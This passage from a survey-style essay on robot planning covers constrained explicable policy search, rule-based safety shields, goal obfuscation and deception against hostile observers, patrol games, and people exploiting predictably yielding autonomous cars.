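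The results also show that people may rate a dangerous behaviour above a safe one, since braking without changing lanes scored higher than changing lanes immediately. The combined reward avoided the danger in this case, but the formula does not guarantee that it always will. In four simulated navigation tasks, Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand to values between 2.0 and 2.8. With a much higher λ, the car might have braked without changing lanes.

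### Separate limits for the task and for harm

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, combine the substitute reward with limits. The robot looks for the policy π that

maximises J_u(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ d₀ and J_C(π) ≤ d₁

J_u, J_R and J_C are the expected totals of the substitute reward, the task reward and a separate cost for harm. The designer sets the minimum task performance d₀ and the maximum harm d₁, and can add more limits for other kinds of harm. *Safe Explicable Planning* used a single limit for both inefficiency and danger. With separate limits, the designer can allow a slow policy while ruling out a fast one that sometimes causes accidents.

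The following illustrative numbers for the cup and the glass show how a limit works. All three options complete the task well enough.

| Option | Expectation score | Risk of a spill |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cup next to the person, past the glass | 0.9 | 10% |
| Put the cup next to the glass, away from the person | 0.3 | 0% |
| Push the glass aside gently, then put the cup next to the person | 0.8 | 1% |

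If the risk of a spill must be at most 2%, the robot rules out the first option and chooses the third, which scores higher than the second.

A weighted sum can give the same answer. If the robot subtracts w times the risk from the score, it chooses the third option for any w between about 1.1 and 50. At w = 10, the totals are −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. But the scale of a substitute reward is arbitrary. If training produced scores ten times as large, the totals at the same w would be 8.0, 3.0 and 7.9, and the robot would choose the option with a 10% risk, even though people's expectations and the danger were unchanged. The 2% limit selects the third option on either scale.

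Sometimes no weight makes a weighted sum select the most expected option within the limit. If the third option had a score of only 0.35, it would still be the most expected option within the limit, but it would beat the second option only at weights below 5 and the first only at weights above 6.1. No weight meets both conditions.

Hanni and colleagues give two reasons against weighted sums. Weights are difficult to set because the quantities are on different scales, and earlier research found that results were highly sensitive to the weight given to safety. A robot can also make up for poor task performance with a higher explicability score, so it is not guaranteed to finish its task. Limits are easier to interpret because an engineer can say how much harm is acceptable without weighing it against a person's surprise.

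Some recent work still uses weighted sums. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward learned from people's choices to the task reward, with a fixed weight of 0.2. People had preferred paths that were shorter, smoother and at a safer distance from obstacles, so the learned reward encouraged more careful behaviour. This can work when people recognise the danger, but people who do not know that a glass is in the way of the arm cannot teach the robot to avoid it.

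#### Learning without breaking the limits

A robot that learns by trial and error can cause harm before it has learned a safe policy. Hanni and colleagues therefore build on Constrained Policy Optimization, an existing method that changes the policy in small steps. At each step, the program estimates how possible changes would affect the substitute reward, the task reward and the harm, then picks the change that raises the substitute reward the most without breaking the limits on the other two. Because these estimates are approximate, a step can still break a limit. The program then uses the next step only to try to bring the policy back within that limit.

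The original method could handle only one limit efficiently, and Hanni and colleagues derive a solution for two. They leave out Gong and Zhang's two terms for randomness because each would need its own weight. As a result, the robot aims for the behaviour people expect most, rather than trying to match the whole range of behaviours they consider plausible.

### Simulations and a demonstration with cups

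In the first simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulated user did not know about the hazards but thought some boxes were fragile and expected the robot to avoid them. A robot that considered only its task pushed a box out of the way. A robot that followed only the user's expectations and one trained with Gong and Zhang's method both avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. The robot with separate limits avoided the boxes and the hazards.

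This is a weak test of whether limits work better than weights, because the other three robots' objectives included no information about the hazards. Adding a penalty for hazards to the weighted sum might have been enough to keep the robot out of them.

The second simulation was a fairer comparison, though only for task performance. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and the user expected it to press two buttons on the way. Hanni and colleagues compared three versions with the same limit on collisions, and all three avoided the obstacles.

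| Version | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| No limit on task performance | Pressed both buttons but performed poorly on its own task |
| Task reward and expectations in a weighted sum | Pressed the nearer button but made random detours |
| Separate limit on task performance | Pressed only the nearer button and avoided a long detour |

The separate limit gave the best task performance. But Hanni and colleagues report only one weight for the weighted sum, and another weight might have narrowed the gap. For harm, which matters most, the main support for limits is still earlier research and the argument about scales.

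The researchers also had a physical robot arm pass cups to a user across a table with a glass on it. When the robot considered only its own task, it put the cup next to the glass. When it did what the user expected, it tipped over the glass, which the researchers had replaced with an empty plastic bottle. A version with a safety limit and a weighted sum lifted the glass out of the way before placing the cup. A version with separate limits gently pushed the glass aside and then put the cup near the user, which took fewer movements. Both versions were safe, so the demonstration supports the limit on task performance more than the limit on harm. It is also unclear whether a person would expect a robot to push a full glass.

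### What the limits do not cover

In all these experiments, Hanni and colleagues assumed they already had the right substitute reward. They left a study with people for later, so it is unknown whether people would find the resulting behaviour more explicable.

A reward learned from real people would contain errors, and a planner can exploit them. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a robot arm used rewards learned from choices between pairs of behaviours. With 500 artificially generated choices, a more thorough search lowered the true return for opening a drawer from 707 to 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With choices made by people, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. The problem disappeared in the drawer task with 2,000 artificial choices, but more data did not help with sliding a plate. In a window-opening task, a more thorough search helped at every amount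 of data.

Separate limits should reduce the damage from such errors. An arm that pulls at empty air earns little task reward, probably less than d₀. The measure of harm also does not depend on the substitute reward, so a mistake about what people expect cannot offset the harm of a spill, as a large enough mistake can in a weighted sum.

The limit on harm applies only to the average across runs. If d₁ is 2.5, the robot can stay within the limit by causing no harm in 95 out of 100 runs and harm of 50 in each of the other five. Even if the risk of a spill is only 1% each time the robot passes a cup, the chance of at least one spill in 100 passes is 63%. The simulation results are averages over eight training runs per method, which is enough to show a general pattern but not to learn much about rare accidents.

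The two limits can also conflict, so that no policy satisfies both. Hanni and colleagues suggest relaxing the limit on task performance in that case, but say this is difficult. Designers must also set the cost for harm correctly. If the robot does not detect the glass, or someone deliberately moves it, the calculated risk will be wrong. Whoever sets d₁ must decide how much harm is acceptable, which is partly a legal question.

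### Using experts' expectations as a safety check

Users' expectations can be dangerous because users may not know the risks. Experts who know the risks can use their own expectations to catch a robot's mistakes. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) applies this idea to a planner that simulates many possible futures before each decision. The planner works out what to do only for the situations it encounters, so engineers have no complete policy to inspect in advance.

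In one of their simulations, a robot follows a path with eight segments, each of which is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot does not know which, but it keeps a probability for each possibility and chooses one of three speeds. An expert writes a rule with gaps, such as "move fast if the probability of a clear segment is at least x", and can require x to be at least 0.9. A solver then fills the gaps so that the rule agrees with as many of the robot's recorded decisions as possible. The finished rule was to move fast if at least one of three conditions held:

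- The probability of a clear segment was at least 0.910.
- The probability of a heavily obstructed segment was at most 0.013.
- The probability of a clear segment was at least 0.838 and that of a lightly obstructed one at least 0.132.

Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke this rule. Many were close to the thresholds, which are only approximate, so the program also measures how far the robot's probabilities p were from probabilities q that satisfy the rule:

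H = √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

The distance H is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The program flagged the four decisions with H above 0.1. In the most extreme case, the robot moved fast although it assigned almost equal probabilities to the three possibilities.

Mazzi and colleagues also tested the method on a simple game with a known optimal policy, after setting one of the planner's parameters incorrectly to cause mistakes. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the rules scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while a standard anomaly detector scored between 0.02 and 0.77. The detector had no help from an expert, so the comparison mainly shows the value of the expert's knowledge.

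#### Blocking unexpected decisions

The same team's *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) uses the rules as a shield, a safety check that blocks decisions before the robot acts. An action remains available if no rule covers it, or if the robot's current probabilities satisfy its rule or come within a small distance of doing so. The planner chooses the best available action. If none are left, it uses a default action that the designer considers safe, such as gathering more information.

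With the shield, the correct value of the planner's parameter on the path with obstructions was 103, and lower values caused more mistakes.

| Parameter | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| 90 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

The first three improvements were statistically significant. The shield helped even when the parameter was correct, because the planner occasionally ran too few simulations to recognise a risk. It also worked even though the solver had fitted the rules to records that contained mistakes. With the parameter set to 50, the shield made little difference because the only rule was about moving fast, and the planner also made many mistakes at lower speeds.

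Hanni and colleagues name shields, which check every decision, as one way to deal with a limit that holds only on average. In the cup example, a rule could forbid the arm to move past a glass unless the glass is empty with probability at least 0.99. The robot could still meet the user's expectations whenever the rule allows. But how well a shield works depends on the expert's rules. A rule about glasses does not protect a vase, and an expert who underestimates how far the arm can safely reach will block harmless plans that the user expects.

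## Hiding a plan from hostile observers

A robot that makes its next task clear to a colleague also makes it clear to a rival who is watching. For example, a guard robot's predictable rounds make it easy to work with but also help intruders avoid it. If some observers are hostile, a robot may need obfuscation, which means planning so that an observer cannot tell its goal or next action.

Zhang and colleagues suggested minimising their two scores, instead of maximising them, to confuse enemies or test defences against unexpected attacks. This would hide a plan only crudely. Minimising explicability (θ) produces actions that an observer cannot label, but an inexplicable plan can still be easy to predict, like the detour around the wall. θ also rises when an observer confidently chooses the wrong label, although that mistake helps the robot. Minimising predictability (β) is closer to the aim,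 because β counts correct guesses about the next task. But both scores are defined for an observer who knows the goal, which is often what the robot most needs to hide. The labels would also have to come from people who think like the enemy.

### What an observer can rule out

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) takes a more precise approach, based on what the observer can see. The observer knows the robot model and a list of candidate goals, but not which goal is the true one. The observer also does not see the robot's actions directly. Each action, together with the state it leads to, produces an observation, and different actions can produce the same observation.

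The observer's belief is the set of all states that fit the observations so far. After each new observation, the observer considers every action the robot could have taken from every state in the belief and keeps the resulting states that match the observation.

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. The observer's sensors show whether the robot lifts a block from the table or puts it on another block, but not which blocks are involved.

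| Robot's action | Observation | States in the belief |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | All three blocks are on the table | 1 |
| Picks up A | The robot lifted a block from the table | 3 |
| Puts A on B | The robot put the block on another one | 6 |

If the candidate goals are "A on B", "B on C" and "C on A", all three are still possible. If a camera also showed which block the robot was holding, the final belief would contain only two states, A on B and A on C. Only the first matches a candidate goal, so the observer would know the goal. Whether a plan hides anything therefore depends on the observer's sensors as well as the robot's actions.

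Kulkarni and colleagues define four kinds of plan, all of which must achieve the robot's true goal.

| Plan | Does the observer know the goal? | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-ambiguous | No | The final belief allows at least k candidate goals | Hide the goal |
| j-legible | No | The final belief allows at most j candidate goals | Reveal the goal |
| ℓ-diverse | Yes | The observations fit at least ℓ plans, and every two of them are at least a distance d apart | Hide the actions |
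| m-similar | Yes | The observations fit at least m plans, and no two of them are more than a distance d apart | Reveal the actions |

The distances between plans are based on actions, causal links or states, the same three options the robot has for comparing its plan with an expected one. Because m must be at least 2, the definition of m-similar plans excludes a plan whose observations fit no other plan, even though such a plan is as clear as possible.

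#### Why it matters when the observer counts

Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a robot that can build a chair from a seat, a back and legs, or a table from a surface and legs. The observer sees what type of part the robot is holding. If the robot picks up legs first, both goals remain possible, but if it picks up a seat, the observer knows it is building a chair.

The formal definitions do not distinguish between these two orders, because they depend only on how many candidate goals remain after the last observation. A chair needs a seat, so by the end the observer knows the goal in either case. To keep both goals possible, the robot would have to take an extra action, such as picking up a table surface.

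One of the paper's plans shows how much an observer can learn before the plan ends. Four blocks stand in a tower, and the robot has to put A on B. The decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The shortest plan takes 6 actions, while the plan that leaves all three goals possible takes 12. In the longer plan, A is already on B after 6 actions, and the robot spends the other 6 moving C and D. An observer who knew the original tower could work out after the sixth action that A was on B, C or D, and that A on B was the only candidate goal the robot could have achieved so far. Only later could the robot have achieved either of the other two.

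The definitions therefore suit an enemy who studies a complete log afterwards. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that hiding a plan is often most useful while the robot is still carrying it out, such as when it is trying to escape a pursuer.

### Finding such plans, and whether they fool people

Deciding whether a k-ambiguous or j-legible plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. A computer can decide this using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and no other problem solvable within that limit is harder. The difficulty comes from planning over sets of states. Five facts allow 2⁵ = 32 states but 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of states.

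This is a worst-case result, and small problems can be much easier. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their planner on 35 standard problems with at most 43 facts and 96 actions. The planner estimates how far the robot is from its true goal and how far the observer's belief is from allowing the decoy goals, then searches for a plan that brings both distances to zero. Finding a plan that left five goals possible took 32 to 56 seconds on average, depending on the domain. Hiding the actions took longer, averaging between 88 seconds and almost 10 minutes. The planner found no sufficiently legible plan for 3 of the 15 blocks problems, because some goals are difficult to reveal through actions alone.

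They also programmed a physical Fetch robot to keep a recipe secret. The robot has to add sugar to a cup without revealing whether it is sugar or salt. It asks the person to stir, which is supposed to distract them, and then pours sugar from an unlabelled container. When it is meant to be clear, it asks the person to pass the labelled sugar. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such plans, but the person's distraction is an assumption written into the action description, so a person who kept watching might learn more than the planner had calculated.

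*Examining the Effectiveness of Obfuscatory Planning Strategies through Human Observation* (Sullivan, Porfirio and colleagues, 2026) tested three obfuscation strategies, inspired by earlier research, with 160 people. In its preliminary results, people had about as much trouble identifying the robot's goals when it followed ordinary optimal plans as when it used these strategies. Optimal plans may therefore already hide a goal fairly well from human observers. If so, extra actions meant to confuse people are wasted effort, though they might still confuse a program that tracks every possible state.

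### Friendly and hostile observers at the same time

A robot may have to inform a teammate and mislead an opponent with the same actions, as a footballer does with a feint. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) extends the framework to this case. The robot tracks each observer's belief about its goal, and tries to act so that the hostile observer still considers many goals possible and the friendly one only a few.

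In one example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Two are at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart. The friendly observer has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from.

| Plan | Pairs possible for the hostile observer | Pairs possible for the friendly observer | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
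| One package from each factory | 6 | 4 | (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4 |
| Both packages from factory A | 6 | 1 | (6 − 1) / 5 = 1 |

The goal difference is the gap between the two counts divided by n − 1, where n is the number of candidate goals. At the maximum of 1, the friendly observer knows the goal and the hostile one has ruled out none of the candidates. The truck can reach this maximum only because it is free to choose the packages. If a customer had ordered one from each factory, loading both from A would not complete the delivery.

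The robot's own operator has to be among the friendly observers, because concealing the plan from them would defeat the purpose of labelling it.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared two ways of finding such plans. An integer program, which describes the problem as equations and inequalities over whole numbers, finds the largest goal difference possible within a fixed number of steps. A faster search accepts any plan that leaves the hostile observer at least k goals to consider and the friendly observer at most j. The integer program achieved larger goal differences on three small domains, but it could not handle three more complex ones, where the search averaged 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. With five candidate goals, a difference of 0.25 means that the hostile observer had one more goal to consider than the friendly observer. The search still did better than planners designed for only one type of observer.

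#### Observers with different views and motives

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, published in February 2026, applies the same idea to movement. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give each observer a field of view and a motive M between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). They measure legibility as

L = Σ P(true goal | path seen so far) · (T − t) / Σ (T − t)

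where t is the current step and T is the last one, so early steps count more. Only the part of the path that an observer can see affects that observer's score. The planner, DUBIOUS, looks for a path with a high value of

Σ M · L, over friendly observers, + Σ |M| · (1 − L), over hostile observers

The robot can hide its plan from hostile observers by heading for a decoy goal and turning away late, or by staying out of their sight. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish the decoy approach, which is deception, from obfuscation that only leaves several goals possible. A deceptive plan makes a false goal look more likely than the true one. If the observer sees everything, this can work only until the robot is so close to the true goal that the true goal becomes the most likely one.

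Yammanuru and colleagues tested DUBIOUS in simulated areas without obstacles. These are the results for a friendly and a hostile observer with overlapping fields of view.

| Fields of view and motives | Path | L for the friendly observer | L for the hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping, +1 and −1 | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Partly overlapping, +1 and −1 | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
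| Partly overlapping, +1 and −1 | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly view (+1) inside hostile view (−0.25) | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| Friendly view (+1) inside hostile view (−0.25) | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile view (−1) inside friendly view (+0.25) | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| Hostile view (−1) inside friendly view (+0.25) | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the views overlapped only partly, the robot could inform the friendly observer in one place and mislead or avoid the hostile one in another. When one view lay inside the other, the friendly observer lost about as much information as the hostile one. With a friendly motive of +1 and a hostile motive of −0.25, the straight line scored better on the stated objective than the planned path (0.57 compared with 0.54). DUBIOUS improves its path by trial and error and does not guarantee the best result.

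The score of 0 for avoidance is also too favourable. Yammanuru and colleagues assume that an observer who never sees the robot gives the true goal a probability of zero. But an observer who considers three goals equally likely could still guess correctly one time in three. Not seeing the robot can even be a clue if only one route avoids the observer's field of view. Lepers and colleagues' method accounts for such clues.

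### What the robot has to know about its observers

To use these methods, the robot has to know who is hostile. If it mistakes a spy for a teammate, it will deliberately reveal its goal to the spy. It also has to know what each observer can see. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that there is nothing to balance if the robot does not know the observers' sensors or if both observers have the same ones.

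Hiding the goal also requires that observers don't share what they know. Suppose there are five candidate goals, A to E, and two hostile observers. One sees enough to narrow the goal to A, B or C, and the other to C, D or E. The plan is 3-ambiguous for each of them, but if they talk to each other, they will know that the goal is C. A friendly observer who passes the truck's barcodes to a hostile one would also give away the goal. Yammanuru and colleagues leave teams of observers to future research, along with observers who move or hide their fields of view.

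A robot's attempt to hide its plan can fail if the observer has an inaccurate model of the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues note that research on hiding plans mostly assumes the observer's model is accurate, whereas research on explicability mostly deals with inaccurate models. For example, a robot might want to look as if it could be heading for either of two rooms. If the observer wrongly believes that the passage to one room is blocked, the observer will conclude that the robot is heading for the other.

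#### How observers reason

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that a hostile observer has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true goal of a k-ambiguous plan, and that a friendly observer has at least a 1/j chance of identifying the true goal of a j-legible plan. Their proof assumes that observers are perfectly rational and consider all candidate goals equally likely. If three goals are possible but a hostile observer knows that the truck goes to the same customer 80% of the time, the observer can guess correctly far more often than one time in three.

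The count also treats a goal as possible if any plan for it fits the observations, however inefficient that plan is. Many observers would expect the robot to be efficient. Suppose the observations fit an optimal plan for one goal, but the best matching plan for another goal costs 3 units more than that goal's optimal plan. An observer who weighs each goal by exp(−extra cost) gives the first goal a probability of 0.95, so the plan hides little from this observer even though it is 2-ambiguous.

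Observers can also learn from experience. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that travelled to its goal 400 times on grid maps with five candidate goals. The observer, a neural network, saw roughly the first half of each path and guessed the goal. After each run, it learned from the full path and the true goal. Existing methods for misleading observers worked at first, but the observer got steadily better at recognising the true goal because the robot kept using similar paths.

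Cao and colleagues developed a method that adjusts the robot's behaviour after every run. After every second run, it also changes the starting point for these adjustments to anticipate how the observer will learn. Throughout the 400 runs, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability with this method than with any other method tested, though the robot's paths were slightly longer. A simpler version that only reacted to the latest run hid the goal less well.

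This is good evidence that a fixed trick stops working against an observer who learns, but weaker evidence that a robot can keep deceiving a real enemy. After every run, the simulated robot received the probabilities the observer had assigned to each goal, information that few enemies would share.

### An observer who can rerun the planner

A hostile observer may have a copy of the robot's planner, so Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish privacy from security. A plan is private if its observations fit several goals. A private plan is also secure if the planner would have produced the same observations whichever of those goals was the true one.

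Suppose a robot is fetching one of two first-aid kits, and the observer's coarse position data fit both. The observer runs the planner twice, once with each kit as the true goal. If only the run for the left kit produces the recorded data, the robot must be fetching that kit, even though the plan is 2-ambiguous.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the planner's estimates to prevent this. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more systematic solution:

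1. Choose k candidate goals at random, including the true one.
2. Pick one of these k goals at random, and plan as if it were the true goal.
3. Find a plan that reaches the real goal and produces the same observations, and carry it out.

The observer can at best discover which goal the robot picked in step 2 by rerunning the planner. That goal is the true one with probability only 1/k, even if the observer knows about the randomisation and has unlimited computing power. This guarantee requires the goals to be independent of one another. The robot also needs plans for all k goals that produce the same observations, which may be impossible if the observer has good sensors.

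The proof covers a single run, and repeated runs can weaken the protection. Suppose a robot pursues goal A on two days and chooses a new set of three goals each time. If the sets are A, B and C on Monday and A, D and E on Tuesday, an observer who knows that the goal has not changed can identify it as A. The robot could avoid this by using the same set every time.

Even a secure plan protects only against observers who watch and draw conclusions. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning* that existing methods for hiding a path's destination do not apply when an observer can also obstruct the robot.

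## Agents that exploit predictable robots or tamper with plans

An intruder who knows that a guard robot is always at the front door can use the back door. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that all the research they survey, on both clear and hidden plans, assumes a passive observer. They describe two more capable kinds of observer. One can get a better view, for instance by moving to higher ground, and the other has its own goals and can help or obstruct the robot.

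In the explicable planning experiment, the people who watched the block-stacking robot had nothing to gain from its mistakes, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the robot would fare against an opponent who responds to it.

### A patrol game

Suppose a robot can guard one of two doors each night. The goods behind the first door are worth 3 and those behind the second are worth 1. An intruder picks a door and takes the goods behind it if the robot is guarding the other one. After weeks of watching, the intruder knows the robot's strategy.

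If the robot always guards the first door, the intruder picks the second, and the owner loses 1. If it always guards the second, the owner loses 3. Now suppose the robot guards the first door with probability p and draws the door at random every night. The expected loss is

3(1 − p) if the intruder picks the first door, and p if the intruder picks the second.

The intruder picks whichever is larger. As p rises, the first loss falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

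3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4

The expected loss is then 0.75 at either door, so knowing the strategy no longer helps the intruder choose. But if the robot chose a door by tossing a coin, the intruder would pick the first door and the expected loss would be 1.5, which is worse than always guarding the first door. Random guarding is better than that fixed plan only if p is between 2/3 and 1.

Researchers who study randomised security patrols call this a Stackelberg game, in which a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker responds to it. Realistic versions add more targets, travel times between them, and attackers who value the targets differently from the owner.

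The intruder may know the probabilities but must not know the result of tonight's draw. An intruder who can see where the robot is standing will always pick the other door, and the expected loss is then 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 3 = 1.5. If the intruder learns the robot's position on a share ε of nights, the expected loss is 0.75 + 0.75ε, which exceeds 1 when ε is above 1/3. A robot that stands in plain view should therefore always guard the first door.

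### Cars that always give way

Unlike the guard and the intruder, road users all want to avoid a crash. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study who gives way at crosswalks, and concluded that pedestrians will be able to behave with impunity because autonomous vehicles avoid risks. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* compares the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when pedestrians have the right of way, because they are more likely to be hurt in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. With an autonomous car, they can be confident that it will stop if it has enough room to brake.

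A simple calculation shows why the doubt matters. Suppose waiting costs a pedestrian d seconds, a crash is as bad as losing U seconds, and the car fails to stop with probability q. The pedestrian gains by stepping out if

q · U < d

If d is 10 and U is a million, even a 1 in 50,000 chance that the car won't stop is enough to keep the pedestrian on the kerb. If the car is certain to stop, that chance, q, is 0, and the pedestrian can step out no matter how bad a crash would be.

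The weakness lies in always yielding, since a car that never yields is just as predictable. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed a virtual-reality experiment in which 50 drivers met three types of autonomous car at intersections. One type always yielded, one never did, and one responded to the other driver, using a neural network trained on encounters between people. Each car matched the driver's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. Adding up the trials gives these totals:

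| Type of car | Human went first, all trials | Human went first when the car had the right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | 54 of 75 (72%) |
| Responds to the driver | 116 of 200 (58%) | 34 of 75 (45%) |
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |

In the experiment in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the yielding car usually lost its turn even when it had the right of way. This does not show that the drivers had learned to exploit it, because they met the three identical-looking types of car in random order. Many may not have known that it was the car's turn, since only 4 of the 50 drivers mentioned the rule of yielding to the car on the right.

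Yang and colleagues also found that drivers hesitated more with the yielding car than with either of the others. It crept towards the intersection at a slow, constant speed, and some drivers could not tell whether it would wait for them, which people need to know before they can take advantage of a yielding car. One driver recalled encounters with Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco in which both sides stopped and waited for up to 30 seconds.

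The responsive car caused the least stress. Drivers also rated its behaviour the most familiar, at 8.27 out of 10, compared with 7.41 for the car that never yielded and 7.30 for the car that always yielded. It kept its turn more often than the car that always yielded. A robot in traffic can therefore do what people expect without always giving way, because people expect other drivers to respond to them.

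#### Evidence from public roads

Drivers tend to cut in closer to autonomous cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of another human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymos and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars. The difference remained among cases with similar speeds (7.51 and 9.25 metres). But gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1% compared with 14.4%).

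Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will not resist, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably. They also note that the Waymo leaves more space ahead, which may make cutting in easier. They treat the higher speed of the drivers who cut in as a sign of exploitation. However, the car cutting in was faster by a median of 6.9 km/h, and a short gap is less risky when the car in front is pulling away.

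There is also anecdotal evidence that people deliberately exploit predictable robots. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs, even when it is not her turn, because she knows they will stop. Her account does not show how common this is.

The findings on pedestrians are mixed. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a public road used by robotaxis. Their trust in autonomous vehicles rose, and it was higher among people who described themselves as more careless or less courteous pedestrians. Chang and colleagues suggest that the cars' safe responses to pedestrians' mistakes strengthened this trust. That fits the first half of Millard-Ball's argument, that people learn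 the cars will stop. The study did not test the second half, that people then take advantage of the cars, and the researchers had told participants to cross as often as possible.

*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) provides evidence against the prediction. In recordings of real traffic, pedestrians gave way somewhat more often to autonomous vehicles than to human drivers when the vehicle was moving relatively fast and the pedestrian slowly. The researchers interpret this as caution towards an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. If so, the caution may fade as people get used to autonomous vehicles. Pedestrians may also hold back because they don't want to be seen behaving badly.

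In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley says Waymos used to let the other driver go first whenever two cars reached a four-way stop together. Waymo has since made them "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. Observers have also seen some Waymos change lanes without signalling, which makes them harder for everyone to predict, including considerate drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues used a dataset introduced in 2021, so their results may not apply to the more assertive cars.

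#### A vehicle that sometimes goes first

The patrol game suggests that a car could make its yielding less certain. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a small self-driving vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each crossed its path 20 times. When a collision was possible, the vehicle chose randomly between full and half speed every half second, with probabilities from a game-theoretic model in which both sides become more likely to slow down as they get closer. Participants knew that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first, but not what it would do next.

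Pedestrians won 57% of the recorded conflicts and the vehicle won 43%. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best if a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle's calculations assumed 100 seconds. By the formula above, someone who would save 1 second and considers a crash as bad as losing 3 seconds will step out unless the vehicle keeps going more than a third of the time. But these pedestrians had little to fear, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a person on board could cut the power.

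The person on board had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved later said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. This is direct evidence that some people exploit a safety mechanism once they know about it. The experiment does not show whether random yielding reduces exploitation, because it did not include a vehicle that always yielded.

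On a real road, the designers of such a car would have to accept some risk of hitting a person. Soni and Fox suggest that the discomfort of a vehicle coming close may be enough to deter people. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should let autonomous cars vary their behaviour as long as this does not compromise collision avoidance. For example, a car could take its turn at a stop sign more firmly but still brake in every emergency. Such variation would discourage only more casual exploitation, because anyone willing to step in front of the car could still make it stop.

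### Showing the task but not the action

A guard robot could show its operator the task label GUARD, along with limits such as "one of the two doors, all night, without leaving the building", and choose at random which door to guard. The operator would know what the robot is doing and what it must not do, but an intruder would not know which door is unguarded. This idea is a deduction from the patrol game, and no experimental results support it.

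A robot that chooses its door at random can still score well on Zhang and colleagues' measures, because the scores reflect how well people can guess the next task, not the next action. If people label guarding either door GUARD and expect the robot to keep guarding, both plans get perfect scores for explicability and predictability. Yet even someone who knows the strategy has only a 3/4 chance of guessing tonight's door. Labels such as GUARD FIRST DOOR would reveal which door the robot had drawn.

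The intruder can still learn something from a public label. If the display shows that the next task is CHARGE, the intruder can wait until the robot leaves for its charger and take the goods worth 3. Knowing the robot's limits can also help the intruder, since a corridor that the robot never enters is unguarded. The robot should therefore show outsiders less about its timing and limits than it shows its operator.

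Randomness also makes faults and tampering harder to notice. Suppose someone has altered the robot so that it always guards the first door. A working robot would do this ten nights in a row with a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so the operator would have little reason for suspicion before the second week. With a protected record of each night's draw, the operator could check the next morning whether the robot had guarded the door that was drawn.

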